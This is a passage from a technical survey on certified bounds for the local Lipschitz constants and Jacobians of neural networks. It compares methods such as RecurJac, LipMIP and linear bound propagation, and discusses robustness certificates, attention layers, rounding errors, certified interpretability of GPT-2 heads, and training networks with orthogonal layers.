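| LipSDP, converted | 21.49 | 27.27 | no result |
| LipMIP | 12.13 (exact) | 102.64 (unfinished) | 456.89 (unfinished) |
| LipBaB | 12.13 | 30.59 | 73.71 |
| RecurJac | 12.38 | 20.25 | 47.23 |
| Linear bounds | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 12.13 | 16.30 | 28.69 |

For the narrowest network, LipMIP computed the exact Lipschitz constant, so we can measure each bound's error. The linear bound is 1% too high, RecurJac's is 2% too high, and the product bound is twice the true value. LipMIP did not finish on the other two networks.

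The pattern is similar for small convolutional networks with 64 inputs. With 4 filters in each of the two convolutional layers, the linear bound was 4.69 and the product bound was 24.38. With 16 filters, the bounds were 30.28 and 51.68, so the linear bound had lost most of its advantage. Splitting for a minute lowered the linear bound only to 28.6.

The next table varies the number of layers, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer and the radius still at 0.1.

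| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |
| LipSDP, converted | 25.88 | 24.57 | 49.00 |
| LipMIP | 15.42 (exact) | 12.32 (exact) | 18,938 (unfinished) |
| LipBaB | 15.42 | 13.74 | 963.83 |
| RecurJac | 15.45 | 13.95 | 195.16 |
| Linear bounds | 16.00 | 13.24 | 35.64 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 15.42 | 12.36 | 30.32 |

With four layers, the linear bound is 7% above the exact Lipschitz constant and RecurJac's is 13% above. With eight layers, RecurJac's bound is more than five times the linear one. The exact constant is unknown in that case, but it is at most 30.32.

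In the last of these tables, the network is fixed, with three layers and 64 neurons per hidden layer, and the radius of the box varies.

| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| LipSDP, converted | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| LipMIP | 15.49 (exact) | 15.71 (exact) | 102.64 (unfinished) | 244.47 (unfinished) |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
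| Linear bounds | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |

At radius 0.01, every local method returns the exact constant. A local constant never falls when the region grows, so the exact value at radius 0.05, which is 15.71, is a lower bound at larger radii. At radius 0.1, splitting gives an upper bound of 16.30, so the unsplit linear bound of 17.45 is between 7% and 11% too high. At radius 0.2, LipSDP gives an upper bound of 27.27, so the linear bound of 40.34 is at least 48% too high and may be more than twice the true value.

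### A discrepancy in the product bounds

In these tables, RecurJac's bound exceeds the product bound at eight layers, and both RecurJac's bound and the linear one exceed it at radius 0.2. In the maximum norm, this should be impossible. Write |W| for the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so the limits that interval propagation finds for an entry of the Jacobian never exceed, in absolute value, the same entry of

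|W_n| |W_(n-1)| ... |W_1|.

The largest row sum of this matrix is at most the product bound, which is the product of the layers' largest row sums. RecurJac's limits are at least as tight as these intervals. If linear bounds and RecurJac start from the same pre-activation limits, the linear bounds are at least as tight as RecurJac's. The two-layer network also contradicts this order, because its linear bound of 16.00 is looser than RecurJac's 15.45.

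The printed numbers therefore can't all be correct bounds on the same quantity from the same limits. The programs may have used different norms or settings, but the paper does not discuss the discrepancy. Running several methods and keeping the smallest result is still good practice, and that result is a valid bound if every method is sound. At radius 0.2, the smallest is LipSDP's 27.27, even though LipSDP does not use the region and the conversion loosens its bound by up to a factor of 4.

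### Image classifiers

Shi and colleagues then bounded the Lipschitz constants of image classifiers around the first 100 test images of each data set. The table shows the averages. The last column gives the change to every pixel, in grey levels out of 255, that the linear bound can certify as harmless when the predicted class leads by 10.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds | Certified change |
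|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s | 0.001 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s | 0.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s | 0.05 |

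The linear bounds are between 1.6 and 28 times tighter than RecurJac's, and the advantage grows with depth on every data set. Five training runs from different random weights gave similar results on MNIST. For the fully connected network, the linear bound averaged 734 (standard deviation 64), while RecurJac's averaged 1,154 (standard deviation 98).

A minute of splitting lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network, which has only 40 hidden neurons, from 688 to 397. The convolutional MNIST network has about 9,000 hidden neurons, and a minute of splitting lowered its bound by 0.3%, from 5,473 to 5,459. Shi and colleagues did not use splitting on the larger networks.

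To see what a bound of a million is worth, take the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and an image whose predicted class leads by a margin of 10. The bound L applies to each score separately. If every pixel changes by at most r, the leading score can fall by Lr while a rival rises by Lr, so the margin can shrink by 2Lr. Brau and colleagues give the same factor of 2 for the maximum norm in their general formula. The answer is safe if

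r < 10 / (2 × 1,049,448) ≈ 0.0000048.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, one grey level is about 0.0039, so the certified change is about 1/800 of a grey level. An image stored with 256 levels cannot change by less than one level, so the certificate covers no stored image except the original. To cover a change of one level, the bound would have to be below 1,275.

These figures use the average bound and assume that the boxes are at least as large as the certified change. Shi and colleagues do not state the radius for the image data sets. A smaller box could have a much smaller bound, so a user who wants a certificate should search for the largest box whose own bound is small enough.

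### Why the bounds become loose

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable. In the first layer, the width of a pre-activation's range is proportional to the radius, and a neuron becomes unstable when this range includes zero. The wider ranges make more neurons unstable in the next layer. Each unstable neuron also widens the limits on the derivatives in earlier layers, which moves the chords there further apart. This feedback helps explain why the linear bound in the radius experiment rises by only 13% between radii of 0.01 and 0.1, but more than doubles between 0.1 and 0.2.

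The error from treating ReLU slopes as independent multiplies with depth. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but on a region around zero, treating the two slopes as independent gives a bound of 2. Applying the function ten times still gives x, while the bound grows to 2^10 = 1,024. RecurJac, linear bounds and the product bound all return this value.

Splitting removes the error only if the program uses each split to update the limits on the other neurons. Once we know that x is positive, every slope in the chain of ten is determined, and the bound falls to 1. Shi and colleagues' procedure does not make these updates, so it still allows the impossible case in which all the slopes are 1, and its bound stays at 1,024 however long it runs.

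Some of the growth in the bounds with width may also come from the bounds becoming looser, rather than from the networks' Lipschitz constants increasing. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the best bound rose from 12.13 to 28.69 as the width increased from 32 to 128. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) proves that with smooth activations, the local Lipschitz constant does not increase with width, either at random initialisation or during lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values. The theorem does not apply to Shi and colleagues' networks, which use ReLUs and ordinary training, but it shows that wider networks need not have larger constants.

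Running time and memory also limit where the bounds can be used. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the first convolutional layer has 28,800 neurons. With 10 outputs, the derivative with respect to this layer has 288,000 entries, and each may need a lower and an upper limit. The original RecurJac program also requires convolutions to be written as ordinary weight matrices. The matrix between the first two convolutional layers would have 720 million entries, nearly all of them zero, and would take 2.9 GB in single precision. Shi and colleagues' program avoids such matrices, but they still had difficulty scaling it to residual networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet.

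Nobody knows how loose the bounds are for the large networks, because exact methods cannot handle networks of that size. Sampled Jacobian norms would provide lower bounds, but Shi and colleagues do not report any for the image classifiers. Even if they did, a large gap between the lower and upper bounds could mean either that the upper bound was loose or that the samples had missed a steep region.

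### Attention layers

For attention layers, the choice of region matters even more, because they have no global Lipschitz constant. The input is a matrix X with one row for each of N tokens, such as words or image patches. One attention head computes

P X W_V, where P = softmax(X A Xᵀ).

The matrices A and W_V come from training. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by W_V.

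Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Call them x₁ and x₂, and set A and W_V to 1. The first output is

p x₁ + (1 − p) x₂, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(x₁x₂ − x₁²)).

At x₁ = 0, both weights are ½, and the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4. This is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100. The x₂² term appears because a small change in x₁ shifts the weights in proportion to x₂, and the effect of that shift on the output is also proportional to x₂. Since the derivative grows without limit as x₂ grows, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

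Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that takes the attention weights into account. In the Euclidean norm, the Jacobian of one head satisfies

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m).

Here m is the largest norm of the softmax's Jacobian over the rows of P. For a row p, this Jacobian is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and Yudin and colleagues prove that its norm is at most

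p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. The expression is ½ if two tokens share all the weight equally. It is close to zero if one token has nearly all the weight, or if the weight is spread evenly over many tokens. On attention weights from a large vision transformer, this estimate of the softmax norm was 3.5% too high on average, compared with 85% for an earlier estimate that uses only p₁.

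The bound holds at a single input. Yudin and colleagues remark that a bound for a neighbourhood follows by continuity, without giving the neighbourhood's size or saying how much the bound must increase. The increase can be large. In the two-token example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, nearly all the weight is on the second token, so m is tiny and the bound is 1.46. Changing x₁ to 0, a distance of 1, gives a derivative of 25.5.

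We can turn the formula into a bound for a region by using the worst value of each factor. The norm of P is at most √N, because no row of P is longer than 1, and m is at most ½. For every X within a distance ε of X₀,

‖J(X)‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ (√N + (‖X₀‖ + ε)² ‖A‖).

In the example, with ε = 1, this gives a bound of about 124. The bound holds over the whole ball, but it no longer gets tighter when attention is concentrated. To keep that advantage, a program would first have to bound the attention weights over the ball, much as bound propagation does for pre-activations.

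Yudin and colleagues also quote an older bound that already holds over a region. If no token is longer than R, then

‖J(X)‖ ≤ √3 ‖W_V‖ (‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N)^½.

For the ball in the example, R is 11 and the bound is about 629. But with many tokens the older bound can be tighter, because it grows with √N while the newer one can grow in proportion to N. Yudin and colleagues found their bound tighter on several vision transformers, but their figures hold at individual inputs, while the older bound holds over a ball.

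### Rounding errors

Rounding affects both the program that computes the bound and the network itself.

Rounding in the bounding program can put a computed upper limit slightly below the true one. Interval arithmetic prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The bounds become slightly looser but stay sound, and a pre-activation that might be zero is always still classified as unstable. Linear bounds need the same care in more places, because the program also rounds the slopes and intercepts of its lines.

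When Shi and colleagues split a neuron, they leave out pre-activations within about 10⁻⁹ of zero, but the bound is still valid. They use the split only to set that neuron's slope to 0 or 1, and they keep the other neurons' original limits, so the two cases still include every combination of slopes that can occur.

Rounding in the network is a different problem because it changes the function we analysed. In single precision, neighbouring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just above 0.5 and about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart near 100. If the smallest possible increase in an input of 0.5 moves an output of 100 by one rounding step, the output changes 128 times as much as the input, even if the exact function is flat.

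If every computed output is within e of the exact one, the rounded network g satisfies

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ + 2e.

A computed margin must therefore exceed 2Lr + 4e to guarantee an unchanged answer. The 4e term is small for most certificates and matters most when the certified radius is close to the rounding step. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius of 0.0000048 is only about 80 rounding steps for a pixel value just above 0.5.

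According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical errors can be exploited to refute claims of robustness. George and colleagues also warn that converting a network to another file format for a verifier can change what it computes, so the proof is about a different network from the one in use. Their framework, TorchLean, reduces this risk by using the same definition of the network to run it, differentiate it and check its bounds in Lean. The bounds can come from external verifiers.

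Jacobian bounds also need a proof that the differentiation step is correct. George and colleagues prove that backpropagation computes the correct derivative for the networks their framework supports, if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. ReLU fails this condition at zero, so a proof for ReLU networks also needs an argument about the Clarke Jacobian.

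## What a Jacobian bound can certify

A bound on a classifier's Jacobian gives a distance around an input within which the classifier's answer cannot change. Suppose the classifier assigns class c to the input x₀. Its margin over a rival class j is

g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

which is positive at x₀. Let L_j be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g_j on the ball of radius R around x₀. At any point x in this ball, at distance r from x₀,

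g_j(x) ≥ g_j(x₀) − L_j r.

The right side is positive if r < g_j(x₀)/L_j. The answer therefore stays the same at every distance below

min(R, the smallest g_j(x₀)/L_j over all rivals j).

Zhang and colleagues use this certificate with RecurJac and credit it to Hein and Andriushchenko and to the paper that introduced CLEVER.

### One constant for the difference of two scores

The certificate uses the Lipschitz constant of the margin, not those of the two scores. Suppose the scores are 10x + 1 and 10x. The margin is always 1, so its constant is 0 and no change in x can alter the answer. But each score has a constant of 10. If we bound the scores separately, we have to allow for the leading score falling by 10r and the other rising by 10r when x changes by r, so we can certify only distances below 1/20.

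The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores never exceeds the sum of the scores' own constants, and it can be much smaller if the scores rise and fall together. The usual training loss for classifiers does not prevent this, because it depends only on differences between scores.

Bounding the difference takes no extra work. We subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row c, which gives a network with one output, and bound that network's gradient. A classifier with 10 classes has nine such margins for each image. The certified changes for the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks came from bounds on separate scores, which is why the calculation has a factor of 2. Bounds on the margins would probably have given larger certified changes.

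### Choosing the radius

The constant has to hold over the whole ball of radius R, because a constant for a smaller ball does not limit the slope outside it. Suppose the example network's output f is the score of the predicted class, and the rival class has a score of 2.3 everywhere. At x₀ = 0.5 the margin is 0.2. The predicted class changes at x = −0.2, where f has fallen to 2.3, so the true safe distance is 0.7.

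The network is flat for positive x, so the local constant is 0 for R up to 0.5 and 1 for larger R:

| R | Local constant | Margin divided by constant | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | unlimited | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unlimited | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without the limit R, the first row would wrongly certify every distance. If R is too large, the constant includes steep parts of the function outside the region the certificate has to cover.

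The best R is the largest for which R times the local constant is at most the margin. Every R gives a valid certificate, so a program can try several values and keep the largest certified distance.

### Adding up the bound over growing radii

Zhang and colleagues improve the certificate by using many radii at once. On the straight line from x₀ to x, the point at distance t from x₀ lies in the ball of radius t. If L(t) is an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant in that ball, the margin falls at a rate of at most L(t) there. Adding up these rates gives

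g(x₀) − g(x) ≤ ∫₀^r L(t) dt,

which is at most r L(r) if L(t) never decreases. The answer is safe at distance r if the integral is smaller than the margin.

In the example, L(t) is 0 up to t = 0.5 and 1 after that, so the integral reaches 0.2 at r = 0.7, which is the true distance. In practice, a program divides the distance into steps and uses the value of L at the outer end of each step, so the sum is never smaller than the integral. With steps of 0.2, the certified distance in the example is 0.6, because the program uses L = 1 for the whole step from 0.4 to 0.6.

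Zhang and colleagues used 30 steps on two fully connected MNIST classifiers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. They trained one version of each network normally and another on adversarial examples, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3. The table shows the certified change to every pixel, averaged over 100 images, with the second-highest-scoring class as the rival.

| Network | Training | RecurJac | Fast-Lip |
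|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | normal | 0.0226 | 0.0180 |
| 3 layers | adversarial | 0.1157 | 0.0964 |
| 4 layers | normal | 0.0210 | 0.0160 |
| 4 layers | adversarial | 0.0735 | 0.0423 |

RecurJac's certified distances are 20% to 74% larger than Fast-Lip's. Adversarial training made them five times as large for the three-layer network and 3.5 times as large for the four-layer network, although they remain well below 0.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an effective defence. The distances are guaranteed, but a larger distance does not prove that one network is more robust than another, because the network with the smaller distance may just be harder to bound.

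### Certificates from the second derivative

The margin certificate uses only pairs of points that include x₀, so it does not need a constant that covers every pair in the ball. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define the anchored Lipschitz constant at x₀, which covers only those pairs. For the example network at 0.5, this constant is 1/3 over all inputs, attained at the bottom of the notch, where f has fallen by 0.25 over a distance of 0.75. Dividing the margin of 0.2 by 1/3 gives a certified distance of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary constant over all inputs. The largest Jacobian norm cannot give this improvement, because the slope in the notch is 1.

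For smooth networks, Entesari and colleagues derive another certificate from the gradient at x₀ and a limit on how quickly it can change. Let m be the margin at x₀, G the norm of its gradient there, and M an upper bound on the gradient's Lipschitz constant. At distance t, the gradient's norm is at most G + Mt. Using this as L(t) in the integral above shows that the margin falls by at most

Gr + Mr²/2.

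Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives the certified distance:

r = (√(G² + 2Mm) − G) / M.

For changes in the maximum norm, G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Suppose the margin is 1, the gradient norm at x₀ is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 5. The ordinary certificate gives a distance of 0.2. The new formula gives 0.62 with M = 2 and 0.13 with M = 100, and it matches the ordinary certificate at M = 40. The second-derivative certificate therefore helps if the network is much flatter at x₀ than at its steepest point and M is not too large.

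To compute M, Entesari and colleagues combine one layer at a time. If the output of a function q is the input of a function p, it follows from the chain rule that the Lipschitz constant of the combined function's derivative is at most

Lip(Dp) Lip(q)² + Lip(p) Lip(Dq),

where Dp and Dq are the two derivatives. The first term covers the change in p's derivative as q(x) moves, and the second covers the change in q's own derivative. The method excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the kinks, so that no finite M exists.

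The same quantities can also prove that an answer changes. If the input moves a distance r in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, the new margin is at most m − Gr + Mr²/2. If this is negative for some r, an adversarial example exists within that distance. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified that 47.16% of the test images keep their correct answer under any change of Euclidean length up to 36/255. They proved that some such change makes the classifier's answer wrong for another 6.45%, so at most 49.74% of the images can keep their correct answer under all such changes. An ordinary search for adversarial examples lowered this upper limit to 48.46%.

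### Comparison with direct bounds on the output

We can also certify an answer without the Jacobian by running interval propagation or CROWN on each margin. The answer cannot change anywhere in the region if every margin has a positive lower bound.

We can compare these direct bounds with the best possible Lipschitz bound for the example network with x from −1 to 1. The output at x = 0 is 2.5 and the exact Lipschitz constant is 1, so the output lies between 1.5 and 3.5.

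| Method | Limits on f(x) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [1, 6] |
| Exact Lipschitz constant, from x = 0 | [1.5, 3.5] |
| CROWN, lower slopes of 1 | [1.5, 3] |
| CROWN, optimised lower slopes | [2.25, 2.75] |
| True range | [2.25, 2.5] |

Even the exact constant certifies less than CROWN here. It gives the steepest slope but not how far f continues at that slope, so the calculation must allow for f falling steadily from 0 to −1. But f falls for only a quarter of that distance and then rises again. If a rival's score is 2 everywhere, the exact constant certifies distances up to 0.5, while CROWN with optimised slopes certifies the whole interval. Adding up the local constant over growing radii does not help, because around 0 it is 1 for every radius.

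A Lipschitz bound can also give a tighter output range than CROWN. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1, which gives the correct range [−1, 1] on the interval from −1 to 1. CROWN with lower slopes of 1 gives [−2, 2], although optimising the slopes recovers the correct range. However, unless they split the interval, the Jacobian methods we have seen return a constant of 2, which also gives [−2, 2].

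Jacobian bounds do better than intervals on small regions where few slopes vary. For x from 0.1 to 0.9, intervals give an output range of [1.7, 4.4]. Linear bounds on the Jacobian, computed from the same pre-activation limits, give a Lipschitz constant of 0 and therefore the exact output, 2.5, as does CROWN.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, direct linear bounds usually certified larger distances than Fast-Lip, especially on deep networks. RecurJac is tighter than Fast-Lip, but Zhang and colleagues compared its certified distances only with Fast-Lip's, not with those from direct linear bounds. These results favour direct bounds for checking a single image.

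The advantage of a Lipschitz constant is that it covers every pair of points in the region. If we know only that the example network's output lies between 2.25 and 2.5, the outputs for two inputs 0.01 apart could differ by as much as 0.25. The Lipschitz constant limits that difference to 0.01. Such a limit is useful when, for example, similar people must receive similar scores.

One constant can also certify the answers for many inputs. If L bounds the margin's constant on a large region, then for any x in it, the answer cannot change within a distance of g(x)/L, or up to the edge of the region if that is closer. Evaluating the network once gives g(x), while a direct method has to compute new bounds around every input. Engineers also use this method to certify the answers of networks built with a known constant.

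### Proving that an output only rises

Some properties, such as monotonicity and the conditions on control barrier functions, concern the derivative itself. An output is monotonic in an input if it only rises, or only falls, as that input increases. If the lower bound on the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is positive throughout a region, the output rises with that input there. This certificate uses the signs of the Jacobian's entries and does not need a norm.

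Shi and colleagues tested it on a network trained on the Adult data set to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its range in the data, kept the others fixed, and bounded the derivative of the high-income score. The table shows the share of people for whom each method proved that the score rises with the feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
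|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the low percentages do not establish this. When the bounds on a derivative include both positive and negative values, the score may both rise and fall, or the bounds may be too loose. A negative derivative at a sampled point would show that the score does fall. When only one input varies, a program could also compute the exact slope of every linear piece of the network across that input's range.

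The proofs apply to the score, and each holds only for a person with those values of the other features. If the network also has a score for low income, the predicted probability of a high income depends on the difference between the two scores, so a proof about the probability would require bounds on the derivative of that difference.

### Regions without stationary points

A stationary point is an input where the gradient is zero. If one entry of the gradient is always positive or always negative in a region, the region contains no stationary point, so an algorithm that follows the gradient cannot get stuck at one in that region. If the region is a box and the entry for input k is always positive, the output is largest where input k is at its upper limit, so we can fix input k at that limit and search over only the other inputs.

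Zhang and colleagues measured how large such regions are for MNIST classifiers with 2 to 10 layers. The networks used leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.3 for negative inputs and had 20 neurons per hidden layer. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they used RecurJac to search for the largest ball around the image in which at least one entry of the gradient of the score for "1" kept its sign.

For the two-layer network, the ball can be arbitrarily large, so the score has no stationary point anywhere. The slope of a leaky ReLU never falls below 0.3, so a Jacobian entry stays positive if 0.3 times the sum of its positive terms exceeds the total size of its negative terms at full slope, and it stays negative in the reverse case. An ordinary ReLU network can have large flat areas, as the example network does for positive x.

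The radius fell steadily as the networks became deeper. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the best adversarial examples become harder to find with depth. But RecurJac's bounds also loosen with depth, which would shrink the certified radius even if the true region stayed the same size. Without an exact calculation for the deeper networks, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

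### Averages over a whole region

The Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest point of a region. Numerical analysts often need an average over the region, especially when they use a network as an approximate solution of a differential equation. They measure errors with function-space norms such as the L² norm, which for a function f with one output is the square root of the integral of f². Sobolev norms also include the squares of derivatives.

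Sampling cannot guarantee the value of such an integral, just as it cannot guarantee the value of a Lipschitz constant. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) uses interval bounds to provide a guarantee. Its program, AdaQuad, divides the region into boxes and bounds the network's output, Jacobian or second derivatives on each box, depending on the norm. These bounds give lower and upper limits on the integrand, which AdaQuad multiplies by the box's volume. Adding the results over all boxes gives lower and upper limits on the integral. AdaQuad then splits the boxes that contribute most to the gap between these limits and repeats the calculation.

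The integral of the squared slope of the example network from −1 to 1 shows how the splitting works. The slope is 1 or −1 over a length of 0.5 and zero elsewhere, so the integral is 0.5. With the tightest possible limits on the slope, the calculation runs as follows:

| Split at | Limits on the integral |
|---|---|
| no split | [0, 2] |
| 0 | [0, 1] |
| −0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| −0.25 | [0.5, 0.5] |

After the first split, the slope on the right half is known to be zero, so that half needs no further splits. A loose bound on a small box also does less harm here than in a Lipschitz calculation, where a single loose box can determine the bound on the largest slope. Here, the loose bound adds to the integral in proportion to the box's volume.

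Gründler and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round if the limits on the integrand tighten at a suitable rate as the boxes shrink. For ReLU networks, they also give a simple test for finding boxes on which the network is linear. The inputs that share a pattern of active and inactive neurons form a convex set, so if all the corners of a box have the same pattern, the whole box does. AdaQuad can then integrate the output exactly over that box. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so the test is practical only in low dimensions. The experiments use networks with one and two inputs.

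AdaQuad is mainly intended for physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to satisfy a differential equation. The residual is the amount by which the network misses the equation at each point. Users normally check the residual at sampled points, whereas AdaQuad bounds its average size over the whole region.

### Extending interpretability findings to a neighbourhood

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what the parts of a trained network do, often by examining one input at a time. They may find, for example, that an attention head gives most of its weight to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a finding still holds when every number in the vectors that represent the tokens may change by up to ε.

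In the first layer, this test does not require a Jacobian. The softmax keeps the order of the attention scores, so the same token receives the most weight as long as its score exceeds all the others. Bounding the difference between two scores is therefore enough, as with a classifier's margin. In the simplest case, this difference is a quadratic polynomial in the input, and the program bounds it term by term. In GPT-2, a normalisation step comes before the scores, so the program adds a bound on the error from approximating that step.

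Wang and colleagues had identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, as heads that find duplicate tokens. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified head 10's main target on every prompt at ε = 0.0005 and on 95% of them at ε = 0.001. For head 1, the figures were 1.7% and 0%. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt.

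A failure to certify does not prove that the attention changes. But in a broader test of the same layer at ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of the attention targets, and a search for counterexamples found none for 72.7%. The bounds are therefore fairly tight in this layer, and the difference between the two heads is probably real.

For later layers, the program needs to know how the earlier layers transform a change in the input. It uses their Jacobian at the original input x₀ as a linear approximation and adds a remainder. If h_i is one output of the earlier layers, the remainder is at most

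ε × the largest value of ‖∇h_i(x) − ∇h_i(x₀)‖₁ over the region,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Guaranteed limits on the Jacobian over the region would bound this quantity, and so would a bound on the second derivative. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead estimate it from 30 sampled points, add an estimated allowance for variation between them, and apply a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The certificates for later layers are therefore not guaranteed.

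The paper nevertheless describes all its certificates as sound. It notes that a product of layer constants gives a guaranteed bound on the remainder, and that this bound was larger than the sampled estimate in every comparison. But this does not make the sampled estimate a guaranteed bound. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, so wrong certificates may be rare. Replacing the estimate with the guaranteed bound would have made the remainder at least 75 times larger on a small four-layer transformer.

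In GPT-2's second layer, at ε = 0.001, the Jacobian method certified 47.9% of the attention targets, compared with 26.9% for intervals and 0.2% for CROWN. The search for counterexamples left 78.1% of the targets unchanged. The Jacobian method's apparent advantage over direct propagation rests on an uneven comparison, because intervals and CROWN use guaranteed bounds at every step and the Jacobian method relies on a sampled remainder.

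## Training networks so that the bounds are tight

So far we have looked for better bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a network that is already trained. We can also train the network so that an easily computed bound, such as the product bound, is close to the true constant.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Lipschitz verification*, give a theoretical reason for doing this. Suppose we add the term

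1,000,000 × relu(z − t)

to a network's output, where z is the value of a neuron in a late layer and t is a constant. If z never exceeds t, the term is always zero and the network computes the same function as before. If z can exceed t, the Lipschitz constant may rise to about a million. Finding out which values z can reach is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell the two cases apart. Kuang and colleagues conclude that every network is hard to verify. Their argument supports a weaker claim, that every network has a slightly larger version that is hard to verify. But suitable training can keep such terms out of the network.

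### Leaving constant neurons out of the product

*Training certifiably robust neural networks with efficient local Lipschitz bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method of this kind. During training, the method computes limits on the pre-activations around each image to find neurons whose output is constant there. If neuron r of layer i is constant, its slope is 0, so row r of W_i and column r of W_(i+1) contribute nothing to the Jacobian. The method deletes them before multiplying the norms.

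In the example network, CROWN shows that the third neuron is always inactive for x from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting its row (2, −2) from W_2 and its entry from W_3 leaves weight matrices with norms of 1, 2 and 1, so the product bound falls from 8 to 2. The true local Lipschitz constant is 0.

Huang and colleagues also clip each ReLU at a learned upper threshold, so that its output is constant for large pre-activations too. With a threshold of 2, the fourth neuron in the example is also constant, because its pre-activation is 2.5 on this region, and the bound becomes 0. But clipping also changes the function. On the interval from −1 to 1, the fourth neuron no longer offsets half of the third neuron's slope, so the true Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 2.

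In 2021, Huang and colleagues reported higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Most later work builds the limit on the Lipschitz constant into the layers.

### Layers with a norm of 1

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It preserves Euclidean length, since

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖²,

so all its singular values are 1, and a network of such layers has a product bound of 1. The difficulty is keeping the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. Brau and colleagues group the solutions by where they impose the constraint.

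One option is to add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, as Parseval Networks did in 2017. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. Repeating this to convergence after every training update would take too long, so implementations run only a few steps. This leaves the matrices close to orthogonal, which does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

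A formula can guarantee that a weight matrix stays orthogonal during training. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of A = θ − θᵀ is orthogonal, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely. In the 2 × 2 case, the exponential is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. After training, the program computes the orthogonal matrix once and stores it. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, works similarly, but Luo and colleagues point out that it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue.

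The optimiser can also move along the set of orthogonal matrices directly. LipNeXt, published in 2026, does this in networks with up to billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues know of no such optimiser for convolutions. LipNeXt avoids convolutions by shifting parts of the image and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices.

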